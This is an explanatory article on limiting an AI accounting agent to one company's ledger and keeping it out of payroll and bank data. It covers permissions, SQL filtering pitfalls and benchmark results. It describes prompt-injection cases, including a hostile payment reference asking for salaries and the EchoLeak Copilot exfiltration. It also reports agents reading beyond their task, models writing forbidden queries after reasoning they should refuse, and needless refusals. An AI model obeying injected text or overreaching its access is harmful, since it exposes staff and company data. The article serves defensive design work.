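# Limiting an AI accounting agent to one company's ledger and keeping it out of payroll and bank details

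## An accounting agent, its identity and the records it needs

Access control for an accounting agent means deciding which financial records the agent can retrieve and enforcing that decision. The agent is a language model that chooses its own steps and carries them out by calling tools, which are functions with fixed inputs, such as a query against an accounting system. It signs in under an identity, as an employee does, and that identity's permissions determine what it can read. Companies in the same group often keep their books in one database, so an identity that can read one company's ledger may also be able to read the others, along with salaries and suppliers' bank account details.

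Engineers limit an accounting agent's access in different ways. Some write the limit into the agent's instructions. Others give the agent its own identity with narrow permissions, tie its access to the authority of the user it serves (delegated access), filter rows inside the database (row-level security), or give the agent only a few fixed tools. A company can combine these methods, so engineers mostly disagree about which one must still work when the others fail.

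### Three companies in one database

Take an invented group of three entities, A, B and C. An entity is one legal company with its own ledger, the record of its posted transactions by account, date and amount. The group keeps all three sets of books in one database, which has these tables:

| Table | What a row holds |
|---|---|
| `gl_entry` | One line of a ledger: entity_id, account, date, amount, description |
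| `vendor` | A supplier's name and contact details |
| `vendor_bank_account` | The bank account into which the group pays a supplier |
| `employee` | A member of staff, with home address and start date |
| `payroll_line` | One item of one person's pay for one month |

Every night at two o'clock an agent reconciles B's ledger. It compares the entries in B's cash account with a file of lines from B's bank statement and drafts a correction wherever the two disagree. Each line in the file has a date, an amount and the reference the payer typed. An import routine has already removed the account numbers. In the morning B's accountant reads the drafts and posts the ones she agrees with.

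For this job the agent needs B's ledger entries and the names of suppliers. It doesn't need A's or C's books, or anyone's salary. The agent's read scope is the set of records and fields it can actually retrieve, which may differ from what it needs or what anyone intended.

### One night's run, from sign-in to rows

No one is at a keyboard at two in the morning, so the program that runs the agent has to sign in as itself. An administrator has already registered the program in the group's directory, the service that keeps the identities of people and software. The program's entry there is called a service principal. Microsoft, which makes the directory product Entra ID, describes it as the object that defines what an application can do and which resources it can reach. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, uses "principal" for the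 entity that receives authorizations and is therefore "the unit of accountability". The administrator also gives the service principal a role, which is a named set of permissions.

The run then follows what Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, called the client credentials grant, the part of the OAuth standard for programs that act without a user. Microsoft documents its own version step by step, and applied to the agent it goes like this:

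1. The program sends the directory its ID, a secret or certificate, and the name of the accounting system. The directory checks them. This is authentication, the verification of who is making a request.
2. The directory returns an access token, a string that stands for certain permissions over a limited time. In Microsoft's example the token lasts 3,599 seconds, one second short of an hour.
3. The program asks the accounting system for B's latest entries and puts the token in the header of the request.
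4. The accounting system confirms that the token has not expired and that its scope covers the records in question, as Hardt's standard requires. An OAuth scope is a named permission that the token carries, such as permission to read accounting transactions. This step enforces authorization, the decision about what an identity may have.
5. The accounting system returns the rows, and the program adds them to the agent's context, the text from which the model works out its next step.

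A program that passes the check in step 1 can still fail the one in step 4. Entra ID can issue a token with no role in it to a program that nobody has authorized for the system it is calling. Microsoft relies on that system to check permissions and reject the program. If the system accepted every genuine token, it would let unauthorized programs in.

Hardt recommends that a program request the smallest scope it needs. In Microsoft's version of the flow, however, the program requests a value called `.default`, and the directory gives it all the permissions that an administrator has configured for it on the target system. The administrator therefore has to limit the program's access earlier, when deciding which permissions to grant.

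In Business Central, Microsoft's accounting product, the first permission granted to a program can be broad. According to Microsoft's *Using service-to-service (S2S) authentication*, a program needs the `API.ReadWrite.All` permission to use the product's ordinary programming interface. This permission covers both reading and writing, and its name doesn't specify a company or a kind of record. The administrator then assigns further permissions inside the product, where Microsoft advises giving only those the integration requires and doesn't allow applications to have the SUPER permission set. The token lets the program use the interface, and the permissions inside the product determine which records it returns. Microsoft's sample code fetches a list of companies and then selects one by its ID. The ID doesn't by itself restrict the program to that company's books, since the program could use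 another company's ID instead.

The agent's token also needs protection. Hardt notes that the standard includes no way for the receiving system to confirm that the program presenting a token is the one the directory issued it to. Anyone who stole a copy of the agent's token could read whatever the agent can read until the token's one-hour limit expired.

### Least privilege and a check on every access

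*Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first section of Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, lists eight design principles for protection. One, least privilege, is that every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or an error. If salaries leak, it also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine, because fewer could have read them.

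Another of the eight principles is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The agent's four-hundredth query of the night should get the same check as its first. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, and an access token can act as such a remembered result. If an administrator withdraws the agent's role at 2:10, a token issued at 2:00 may keep working until nearly 3:00 unless the accounting system looks up the current permissions itself.

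The wording of the permissions also matters. "Everything except payroll and bank details" and "B's ledger entries and supplier names" might both keep the agent out of `payroll_line` today. But if somebody later adds a table of staff loans, the agent can read it immediately under the first wording, while under the second it can't until a person grants access. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for the second approach, which they called fail-safe defaults. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon complains about, whereas a mistake in a list of exclusions tends to allow access, which can go unnoticed for a long time because the work carries on as usual.

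Agents generally make least privilege harder to apply. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that the developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can fix its permissions in advance, whereas an agent gets its task from a user's request, and the next request may change it. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site for software projects, and then to summarize the same issue. Only the first request requires write access, and only to one comment box. The reconciliation agent avoids most of this problem because its task is the same every night, so a person can define its permissions once. An assistant that answered whatever the finance staff asked would be much harder to restrict.

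The agent that reconciles B's ledger might have the permissions below. "Create" means drafting a record, "post" means making a ledger entry final, and "export" means copying records in bulk out of the accounting system.

| Record type | Read | Create | Post | Export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's ledger entries | Yes: matching needs the date, amount and description | Yes, drafts only: the accountant needs a proposal to review | No: the preparer of an entry should not approve it | No: the drafts stay in the accounting system |
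| A's and C's ledger entries | No: B's side of any deal with them is in B's ledger | No: the agent corrects B's books only | No: each entity's accountant posts its entries | No: the task uses none of them |
| `vendor` | Yes, names only: the agent must tell whose payment it is matching | No: a new supplier is a new payee | No: supplier records have no posting step | No: a supplier list would help an impostor |
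| `vendor_bank_account` | No: the match uses amounts and dates | No: a new account number can redirect a payment | No: bank details have no posting step | No: a copied number makes a forged request credible |
| `employee` | No: matching B's payments involves no staff records | No: a fictitious employee could draw pay | No: staff records have no posting step | No: the task has no use for home addresses |
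| `payroll_line` | No: wages reach the ledger as a monthly total | No: payroll staff decide what goes on a payslip | No: payroll staff post the pay run | No: a file of salaries could reach anyone |

### Why payroll and bank details stay out

Salaries are personal data, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers in the European Union. Article 5(1)(c), as the British regulator ICO quotes it, requires that personal data be "limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Under this principle, called data minimisation, the ICO advises identifying the least personal data that will serve the purpose and holding no more. In the invented group, payroll staff post B's wages each month as a single total. The agent matches that total against the money that left the bank, so it does not need to know what each person earned.

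Article 5(1)(b) also has some bearing, because it limits a company to using data for the purposes for which it collected them and for compatible ones, as explained in *Data Protection Principles*, a guide from Malta's regulator, the IDPC. A company collects salary figures to pay people, but reconciling the books might well count as a compatible purpose, so minimisation looks like the stronger basis for the exclusion.

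Article 25 applies the same idea to system design. Under its first paragraph, in *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the duty already applies when a company is choosing how it will process the data. The second paragraph, which the German consultancy DATUREX reproduces, requires measures that by default limit processing to the data each purpose needs, including how much data is processed and how accessible it is. A payroll table that the agent could open but never does would therefore be hard to defend. The European Data Protection Board went further in draft guidelines, which called for access controls across the whole flow of data during processing, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on Data Protection by Design and by Default*. For an agent, that flow would plausibly include its context and its logs. None of these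 rules bars agents from payroll work as such, since an agent that prepared payslips would need payroll data and the necessity test would allow for that.

Payment fraud is a better reason than the GDPR for withholding bank details, because the GDPR protects natural persons and mostly does not cover a limited company's account number. Anyone who can change the number in `vendor_bank_account` can divert that supplier's next payment, even if the invoice is genuine. The nightly reconciliation would not catch this, because the payment would still match the ledger by date and amount. Copied details are also dangerous, even if nobody can alter the originals. A fraudster who knows a supplier's account number and the amount of its open invoice can write a convincing letter saying the supplier has changed banks, quoting the old number as proof of identity.

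Accountants have a further reason for such limits, separation of duties, which means dividing a transaction among several people so that a fraud needs more than one of them. Agentic CPA, an unsigned blog about agents in accounting, gives the usual examples: the person who creates suppliers does not approve invoices, and the person who approves invoices does not write the cheques. The blog suggests the same division for agents, with one identity that drafts invoices, another that posts them, and no access to payroll for either. Saltzer and Schroeder described a computing version of the rule, separation of privilege, in which a mechanism needs two keys so that no single deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Both rules mainly limit what an identity can do, so they support the refusals under "create" and "post" more directly than those under "read". They still give some support to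 limits on reading, since the division works partly because each person sees only part of the transaction.

### Why reading matters when writing is blocked

A read-only agent can still leak information. Saltzer and Schroeder treated the unauthorized release of information as a violation separate from unauthorized changes to it, and noted that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system. They also observed that controlling information after its release is much harder than controlling the release. In their example, a tax adviser receives a client's income figures and passes them on to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Few computer systems of their day could prevent this kind of disclosure.

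An agent releases information whenever it reads a row, because the row enters its context. If another company hosts the model, the row leaves the group's own systems at that point, regardless of the export rules in the table above. Even an agent that cannot create or post records writes text, so a salary in its context can appear in the explanation it attaches to a draft. The salary can also appear in the logs. Developers often log each tool call and its result to trace errors, and the people who read those logs may not have permission to open the ledger. Some agents also carry notes from one session to the next, and Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, warn that such an agent can accidentally reveal sensitive data from an earlier session.

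All of that can happen without an attacker. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in the material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an AI travel agent that queries a flight-search tool. The tool's reply includes a note field with an instruction to authorize a $500 payment to the attacker. They also describe manipulations that lead agents to disclose information, and consider the risk greater when an agent has overly broad access to data.

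Real products have had this weakness. Agentic CPA describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads its user's email. An attacker sent a message with hidden instructions, Copilot read it during ordinary work, and business data went to an outside address without the user clicking anything. Christodorescu and colleagues include an exfiltration attack on Microsoft Copilot among their 11 case studies and say it violated principles including least privilege and complete mediation.

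B's agent has a similar vulnerability. Anyone who pays B a small sum can write anything in the payment reference, which the agent reads the same night. Suppose a payer uses it to tell the agent to list staff and their salaries in the notes to the next draft. If the agent follows the instruction and its identity can read `payroll_line`, it will put the salaries in a note that everyone with access to the drafts can read, without posting anything. If its identity cannot read that table, the agent may still try, but the query will return an error or no rows.

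## Why a shared accounting database makes it easy to read too much

A's, B's and C's ledger lines all sit in one table, `gl_entry`, and only the value in the `entity_id` column tells them apart. Suppose the table has 60,000 lines and 4,000 of them are B's. To get those 4,000, the agent runs a query in SQL, the standard language for relational databases:

```sql
SELECT account, date, amount, description
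FROM gl_entry
WHERE entity_id = 'B';
```

If the agent leaves out the last line, the database returns all 60,000 lines, including 56,000 that belong to A and C. It gives no error, because a query without a `WHERE` clause is valid SQL and the agent's identity has permission to read the table. The results also don't show which company each line belongs to, because the query didn't request the `entity_id` column.

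Someone might notice 60,000 rows where there are usually 4,000, but a wrong total is harder to spot. If the agent adds up the cash account without the condition, it gets the combined cash of all three companies as a single figure that looks like any other balance. The reconciliation would probably catch this mistake, because the figure won't match B's bank statement. But if someone asks the agent which supplier received the most money from B this year, there is no bank statement to check the answer against.

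Programmers can also forget the company filter when they write the tools that query the database. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) counts one opportunity for this mistake for every combination of a tool and a company-specific table. Twenty tools that query thirty such tables would create up to 600 opportunities, and each omission would expose other companies' rows without an error message.

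### How the storage layout changes the damage

Accounting products keep several companies' books in three main ways, and the same careless query has different results in each.

| Layout | What an unfiltered ledger query returns | What else would expose A and C |
|---|---|---|
| All entities in the same tables, with an entity column | All 60,000 lines | Nothing else has to go wrong |
| Separate tables for each entity in one database | B's 4,000 lines, if the query names B's table | A query that names A's or C's table, under an identity that can read it |
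| A separate database for each entity | B's 4,000 lines, if the program has connected to B's database | A connection to A's or C's database, with a login that works there |

Dynamics 365 Finance, Microsoft's accounting product for larger companies, stores different companies' records in the same tables. According to Microsoft's *Company concept*, every table that deals with a company has a `DataAreaID` field, which holds a company code of three or four characters. The company is also a security boundary, so a user whose roles cover one company can't do business in another.

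The product often adds the company filter itself. According to Microsoft's *Cross-company behavior of data entities*, code in X++, the product's programming language, gets only the current company's rows unless the programmer requests more. Outside programs usually connect through OData, a web standard for querying data, and published descriptions conflict on whether OData requests are filtered by company. Microsoft says in the same document that OData results have no company filter and that the caller must add one. Sikich, a consultancy, says that OData requests run in the user's default company unless the caller adds `cross-company=true` to the web address. A Microsoft support article recommends that parameter for reading several companies at once, which fits Sikich's description better.

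An administrator shouldn't rely on the default company in either case, because the caller can override it. Microsoft explains how a program can change its own default company with one request and read the other company's data with the next. The account's permissions set the lasting limit on which companies it can read.

SAP's software also uses shared tables, but it separates companies at two levels. The first is the client, a division of the system with its own independent data. SAP's *Introducing the Concept of Clients* gives an example of two companies in clients 007 and 008. Both companies' customers are in the table `KNA1`, with different values in the `MANDT` field, and SAP's applications put the client number in the `WHERE` clause of their queries. The second level is the company code. One client can hold several subsidiaries, each with its own company code and complete set of accounts.

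A group like the invented one might well run A, B and C as three company codes in a single client. All three would then have the same client number, so the client filter would not separate them. Somebody would also have to restrict the agent by company code.

Even the client filter depends on how a program reaches the data. SAP adds it automatically to queries in ABAP SQL, the query language built into SAP's programming language, but programmers can turn it off for a query with the documented addition `CLIENT SPECIFIED`. Native SQL, which passes statements more directly to the database, has no automatic client handling and bypasses the access rules attached to SAP's data views, as SAP (2018) warned in a summary of the rules for developers. SAP's *AMDP* documentation, on procedures that run inside the database, also tells programmers to select the client explicitly. If an engineer connected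 an agent straight to the database for convenience, the agent would therefore lose protection that ordinary SAP users get automatically.

Business Central, Microsoft's product for smaller companies, gives each company its own tables. azurecurve, a third-party reference to the product's tables, lists one whose database name begins with `CRONUS UK Ltd_$Company Information`, so the company's name is part of the table's name. Infor's *Companies* describes the same arrangement in Infor LN, another business system. With separate tables, a query on company B's ledger table can't return company A's lines, even if the agent writes the query badly.

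An administrator can make an equivalent mistake in Business Central when assigning a permission set (a bundle of permissions) to a user. According to Microsoft's *Assign permissions to users and groups*, the set applies to every company if the administrator leaves the Company field blank. This exposes the same books as a missing `WHERE` clause, and it does so for every later query as well. Some tables also aren't separated by company, because a developer can set a table's `DataPerCompany` property to false, which Microsoft notes makes its data common to all companies in the database.

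Groups sometimes undo the separation on purpose. *Operate Multiple Companies with 1 BC Company with Dimension 1*, a partner's listing on Microsoft AppSource, suggests putting many small, similar companies into a single Business Central company and telling them apart by a dimension, a label on each entry. It is meant for groups that want one chart of accounts or want to send invoices for several companies at once. Their companies then share tables with an entity column, even though the product's documentation describes separate tables.

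Separate databases give the strongest separation of the three. Microsoft's *Separating Application Data from Business Data* describes this option for Dynamics NAV, the predecessor of Business Central, with one database for the application and several for business data. Microsoft intended this for hosting companies with many customers, but a group could divide its legal entities the same way. Preparing group accounts would then take more work, because somebody would have to combine figures from three databases. If the group copied all three into one reporting database to make that easier, it would have a shared ledger table again and would have to keep the agent out of it.

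### A correct filter and an unfiltered join

The agent can filter the ledger correctly and still read another company's records. Suppose each line in `gl_entry` also has a `vendor_id`, which points to a supplier in the `vendor` table, and each row of `vendor` has an `entity_id` for the company that set up the supplier. To put suppliers' names beside B's payments, the agent joins the two tables:

```sql
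SELECT g.date, g.amount, v.name, v.phone
FROM gl_entry g
JOIN vendor v ON v.vendor_id = g.vendor_id
WHERE g.entity_id = 'B';
```

The condition in the last line restricts only `gl_entry`, not `vendor`. This is often harmless, because most of B's payments go to suppliers that B set up. But if B once paid a bill on A's behalf, one of B's ledger lines may point to a supplier record that A created. The query then returns the name and telephone number of A's contact at that supplier. The result looks normal because it still has exactly one row for each payment.

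If each company instead numbers its own suppliers from 1, supplier 7 could be three different businesses, and a join on the number alone would return each of B's payments to supplier 7 three times, once with each name. Somebody would probably notice the duplicates. To prevent both errors, the agent has to add `AND v.entity_id = g.entity_id` to the join, and an equivalent condition for every other company-specific table it joins. That condition also hides the supplier name in A's record from B's agent, so the group has to decide whether the agent should see it.

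Microsoft's documentation for Dynamics 365 Finance shows how changing the order of tables in a view can remove its company filter. A view is a saved query that programs can read like a table. The example view joins `CustTable`, where each customer belongs to a company, to `DirPartyTable`, which holds names for all companies and has no company column. When `CustTable` is the main table, the view includes the company column and Microsoft's software filters on it. If a developer makes `DirPartyTable` the main table instead, the view loses that column, and the software ignores the setting that should restrict the view to one company. The view still returns customers' account numbers from `CustTable`, but an agent reading it would have no company column to filter on.

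### How often references crossed in one real database

The danger of an unfiltered join depends on how often one company's records point to another's. Baig and colleagues measured this in a commercial property-management database that several hotels share. Each hotel is a tenant, a customer whose data the system is supposed to keep separate from the others'. They checked relationships between tables across the whole database for rows that pointed to another hotel's records.

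About two fifths of the relationships crossed a tenant boundary at least once. In the worst one, 15.72% of rows did. This happened because the hotels shared a registry of guests. When a guest who had stayed at one hotel booked another, the new booking could point to the record the earlier hotel had created. Every crossing record the researchers inspected contained a name and a telephone number. A query that filtered bookings correctly but didn't filter guests would have disclosed those details to the wrong hotel.

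Another relationship from the same table crossed in only 0.0014% of rows, about one in 70,000. A programmer who tested a join on a few hundred rows would almost certainly have seen no crossing. The researchers concluded that neither table names nor traffic give a reliable estimate of the risk. An earlier version of their system also made such reads hard to find afterwards, because its audit log recorded only the main table in a query, not the tables joined to it.

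The audit also found that more than three quarters of the rows in one busy table had no tenant value. Any filter by tenant hides these rows, which keeps the wrong reader from seeing them but can make totals badly incomplete. In a ledger, the same gap would leave a reconciliation agent without entries it needed, and somebody might then remove the filter to get the reconciliation working.

This evidence comes from one deployment, which was not an accounting system. Three of the paper's four authors work for the company that runs it. The paper withholds the number of tables and records, so outsiders can't tell how many relationships "two fifths" represents. It predicts that the mechanism will carry over to other databases, but not the percentages. Accounting is plausibly one such case, because companies in a group often buy from the same suppliers and sometimes pay each other's bills. But a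 group can learn its own exposure only by counting the crossings in its own ledger.

### How accounts end up with too much access

An unfiltered query can return only what the agent's identity has permission to read. If that identity could read only B's records, forgetting the filter would not expose any other company's data. But identities often have much wider permissions, usually granted for reasons that seemed sensible at the time.

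Reporting accounts are a common example. A finance director wants figures for the whole group, so the reporting tool needs to read every company. *Assign permissions in Business Central*, a set-up guide for one such tool, tells administrators to give the tool's account general read permissions. It also tells them to leave the Company column blank when they assign the tool's own permission set, so that the set isn't limited to one company. That is reasonable for a group report, but it becomes a problem when an engineer who needs a login for B's reconciliation agent reuses a reporting account because it already works.

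Separate accounts also take work to set up and maintain. The Microsoft support article on `cross-company=true` is for customers who don't want to create an account for each legal entity in Dynamics 365 Finance. Its solution is one account that can query all the companies it has access to. This saves effort, but every program using the account can then read as much as the program that needs the most access.

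Some roles give access to all data by design. In SQL Server, the database under both of Microsoft's products, members of the built-in role `db_datareader` can read every user table in the database. The role also covers tables added later, so it has the same weakness as a permission worded "everything except payroll and bank details". Business Central has a permission set called SUPER (DATA), which lets a user read, change and delete all data within the licence. Microsoft describes it as typical for an accounting manager, and an agent running under that manager's login would have the same access.

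Permissions also grow during a project. Microsoft's guidance on agent identities describes a team that gives an agent a broad Reader role because this is quick and the task seems to require only reading. The task then expands to fixing the problems the agent finds, and the team grants wider write access than it intended. In another pattern, a team grants an administrator's role to get a pilot working and never narrows it. Temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in the same way. Microsoft adds that several roles, each reasonable alone, can together allow something nobody approved.

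Microsoft gives no figures for how common any of this is. The Hacker News published a similar description of agents that share service accounts with broad permissions, but it came from Wing Security, which sells software for finding such permissions. The descriptions are believable mainly because, as Saltzer and Schroeder noted, people soon complain about a missing permission, while an excessive one can go unnoticed.

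### Why an agent is riskier than a fixed report

A fixed report can have the same broad permissions for years and never use most of them. A programmer writes its query once, a colleague can review it, and the same query runs every night with the same filter. Permission to read A's payroll would still be a weakness, since someone could steal the report's credentials, but the report itself would never open the payroll table.

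An agent that writes its own SQL composes a new query each time and can leave out the company filter in any of them. Suppose, as an illustration, that it runs 400 queries a night and omits the filter from one in a thousand on average. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one unfiltered query in a night is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33%. Over a 30-day month, it would average 12 unfiltered queries. A good model may do much better, but checking past queries can't establish that new ones will be correct.

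Agents also explore the database to find records. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and Microsoft offers an MCP server, which provides such tools, for Dynamics 365 Finance. One tool finds record types that might match what the agent is looking for, and another describes their fields. The agent can then read the records, using SQL from version 10.0.48 of the product onward. Microsoft's older server, which is being retired in 2026, had 13 tools for specific business functions. The new server shows the agent only the record types that the agent's security role covers and rejects calls to anything else. The role therefore matters much more than it did for a fixed report, because the agent may find and use any permission in it.

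Business Central's MCP server also gives agents read-only access by default to every API page the product exposes (a set of records that outside programs can request), according to Microsoft. An administrator can limit agents to a list of pages instead. However, Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, allows each agent only 70 tools, so an administrator with a longer list may turn on Dynamic Tool Mode, in which the agent searches for tools as it works. With that mode on, another setting, Discover Additional Objects, lets the agent read pages that aren't on the list. According to Microsoft's overview, the program that connects to the server specifies the company in a header, and everything runs with the signed-in user's permissions. If an administrator had left that user's Company field blank, changing the company name in the header would open another company's books.

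People who use the ledger know things that the permission system doesn't record. B's accountant knows that she works for B, so if A's customers appeared on her screen, she would probably realise that something was wrong and close the page. An agent may notice too, but it can also take the successful query as a sign that it was allowed to see the result. In Baig and colleagues' tool experiment, one agent observed that a successful call did not prove authorization and asked the user to confirm clearance, but still included the other hotel's figures in its answer.

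## The case for instructing the agent and relying on its judgement

An engineer can leave the agent's permissions broad and write the limit into its instructions, the text the program puts in the model's context before each run. For the nightly reconciliation, the instructions might tell the agent to read only B's ledger entries and supplier names, and never to open payroll or bank details. The database would still return a salary if the agent requested one, so the limit depends on the model following the instructions every time.

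### Why need is hard to write as a permission

A permission covers a table, a column or a set of rows, but whether the agent needs a record depends on its task. Suppose B's September wages are €1,200 higher in the ledger than the amount that left the bank. On most nights the agent has no use for `payroll_line`, but this time the difference would be explained by one line in it, for an employee whose bank returned the payment. An administrator could open the table, which would let the agent read everyone's pay, or keep it closed, which would leave the accountant to find the line herself. A model that understood why payroll is off limits could search for a €1,200 payment, read that line and leave the others alone. This exception would be hard to write as a rule in advance because it depends on what the agent finds.

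Instructions are also quick to change. B's accountant can edit a sentence in a minute and the next run will use it, while a change to a database role usually needs an administrator.

A model that knows the access policy can also be more helpful when it can't get the data a user asks for. Fei and Yang (2026) give an example in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, which covers systems that turn a question in ordinary language into a database query. A sales analyst asks which departments earn the most revenue per employee. The system writes a correct query, but the database rejects it because it uses a staff table the analyst can't read. Nothing leaks, but the analyst gets only an error. A system that took the policy into account could have explained the refusal or looked for a permitted way to answer. Fei and Yang still want the database to enforce the policy, with the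 model's judgement as an addition.

### How well models follow a stated policy

Fei and Yang's benchmark tests this judgement directly. They took questions from three existing collections, Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench, which cover 53 databases. For each database, a language model invented plausible roles and listed the columns each role could use. Four people with database expertise reviewed the roles, and three of them had to approve each set. A program then identified the columns used in the correct query for each question, and labelled the request as allowed if the role could use all of them. This produced 21,502 question-role pairs.

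Thirteen models received the question, a description of the database and the role's policy, and had to write a query or refuse. The table shows five of these models. The first figure in each cell is the violation rate, the share of all requests for which the model broke the policy or answered when it should have refused. The second is the share that it refused even though the policy allowed them.

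| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% / 2.0% | 10.5% / 0.7% | 17.8% / 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% / 3.0% | 7.7% / 1.8% | 13.3% / 8.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoning | 2.1% / 2.4% | 8.8% / 1.4% | 26.8% / 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% / 2.1% | 21.2% / 0.9% | 35.3% / 3.8% |
| Snowflake-R1-7b | 48.7% / 0.1% | 65.1% / 0.1% | 82.0% / 0.3% |

Snowflake-R1-7b, a small model trained to write SQL, almost never refused. The stronger general models did well on Spider, whose databases average about 22 columns, but much worse on LiveSQLBench, where the average is about 96. Violations were also more common when the correct query needed more joins. Accounting databases are large and querying them takes many joins, so the LiveSQLBench figures are probably the better guide.

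However, the violation rate overstates how much data would leak. GPT-5-mini committed about 194 violations in each pass through BIRD's 1,534 questions. In about 126, it used only permitted columns, so its answer was probably wrong but exposed nothing forbidden. It named real, forbidden columns in about 69, or 4.5% of the questions.

Leaving the forbidden columns out of the description that the model sees does not reliably prevent those cases. When Fei and Yang did this, four open-weight models tried to use forbidden columns less often, but GPT-5-mini did so about 144 times, twice as often as before. It had to guess the names, and `payroll_line` would be easy to guess.

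The test closest to B's case used a policy that limited roles to certain rows, such as those for one department or region. It was small, with 298 pairs of a question and a role from five databases. GPT-5 violated the policy in 2.2% of requests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2.8%, compared with 26% for the older GPT-4o-mini. The two better models also wrongly refused 9% to 10% of all requests. All thirteen models in the benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, which is some support for relying on judgement.

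Less encouragingly, a model can reach the right conclusion and then act against it. Fei and Yang found that Snowflake-R1-7b frequently reasoned that it should refuse a request and then wrote the query anyway. Similarly, the agent that questioned its own authorization in the hotel experiment still printed the other hotel's figures.

### A second model as a checker, and training on permissions

Engineers can strengthen this approach by having a second model check each query before it runs. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested this on versions of Spider and BIRD with four roles per database. The first model wrote a query without considering permissions. The second received the query, the user's identity and the policy, listed the tables and columns the query used, and decided whether to allow it. The models, including GPT-4o-mini and Mistral 7B, were small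 or are now old, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

The researchers scored refusals with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of refusals that were right) and recall (the share of forbidden requests refused). A perfect system scores 1. On Spider, adding a checker raised Mistral 7B from 0.60 to 0.87 and GPT-4o-mini from 0.80 to 0.88. On BIRD, GPT-4o-mini with a checker refused 94.7% of forbidden requests, so about one in 19 got through, and more than a fifth of its refusals blocked something the policy allowed. Its F1 also fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones.

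Both teams marked the models' answers with a program that compared the columns in a query with the policy. A company could use such a program as its checker, and for a rule about tables and columns it would be more reliable than a second model. A second model would be more useful for deciding whether tonight's reconciliation needs the payroll line, which a program can't work out, but neither benchmark tested that. A separate checker may also be safer because it doesn't have to read B's payment references, so an instruction hidden in one is less likely to reach it unless the agent copies the text into its query.

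Developers can also train a model on permissions. After Klisura and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on examples from Spider, it scored 0.93 there but only 0.66 on BIRD. Fei and Yang had a similar result with Qwen2.5-14B. Training on Spider cut its violations there from 36.9% to 4.3% of requests, but raised wrongful refusals from 0.5% to 19.9%. On LiveSQLBench, violations fell from 59.4% to 9.4%, but the model refused roughly two thirds of the requests it should have answered. Fei and Yang concluded that it had become biased towards refusing and hadn't learned to apply policies in general. They expect that a company might have to train separately for each database, and it would then lose the main convenience of instructions.

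### How much agents read beyond the request

An agent can obey every prohibition and still read more than its task requires. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *OverAct* across eight domains, including banking and HR systems. Each domain had six tools, such as one that returns a current-account balance and another that returns the account holder's name, address and phone number. Two annotators read each request strictly literally and marked the smallest set of tools it needed. The researchers wrote precise, moderate and vague versions of the requests, making 720 episodes, and ran seven models three times on each.

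All seven models called more tools than necessary on average, from 1.18 times the minimum for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 times for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. This came to about 0.7 extra calls per episode. DeepSeek-v3's low figure is partly misleading because it made only 80% of the calls the tasks needed.

The wording of the request mattered more than any other measured factor. Precise requests brought near-perfect compliance, while vague ones led to about 2.7 times the minimum access. In one banking episode, the user vaguely asked for an update on their finances. The annotated minimum was the current-account balance, but the agent also fetched transactions, savings, cards and account details. Many users would want some of this extra information. When people judged 340 extra calls, they considered 71% unwanted and 12% wanted. For precise requests, they considered 93% of the extra calls unwanted and none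 wanted.

The researchers explain the pattern with a simple decision rule. Let θ be the agent's estimate of the probability that a task needs a certain tool. Leaving out a necessary call costs c⁻, and making an unnecessary one costs c⁺. Calling the tool is the better choice when θc⁻ > (1 − θ)c⁺, or

θ > c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺).

If the agent treats a missing record as nine times as bad as an unnecessary one, it will call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being useful. A vague request puts many tools above that threshold. The researchers offer this as an interpretation and don't claim to have found the rule inside the models. It fits their finding that changing the randomness of the output made no significant difference.

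They also tried adding instructions to the prompt:

| Added instruction | Tools called, relative to the minimum | Needed tools that the agent called |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 93% |
| State the user's request before acting | 1.74 | 96% |
| Do only what the user explicitly requested | 1.42 | 89% |
| Access the minimum data and follow least privilege | 1.18 | 86% |
| Ask a question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 74% |
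| Use only the tools on this exact list | 0.96 | 95% |

The instruction about minimum data worked quite well, given that it was only two sentences long. With it, extra calls reached about 60% fewer categories of personal data on average across the seven models, although the agents also missed more of the data they needed. The 74% figure for asking questions is too harsh, because agents that asked a question never got an answer and the episode was counted as a failure.

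The exact list worked best, but when the researchers added unnecessary tools to it, the models used those tools roughly in proportion to their number. Someone who can write the exact list could also remove all the other tools, so the agent wouldn't have to follow an instruction.

Usually nobody knows the exact list, so the researchers also designed a form of self-review called SelfAudit. Before making any calls, the agent does the following:

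1. It lists the tools it plans to call and says why the request needs each one.
2. It identifies the words in the request that justify each call.
3. It removes every call that it can't justify from those words, and makes the rest.

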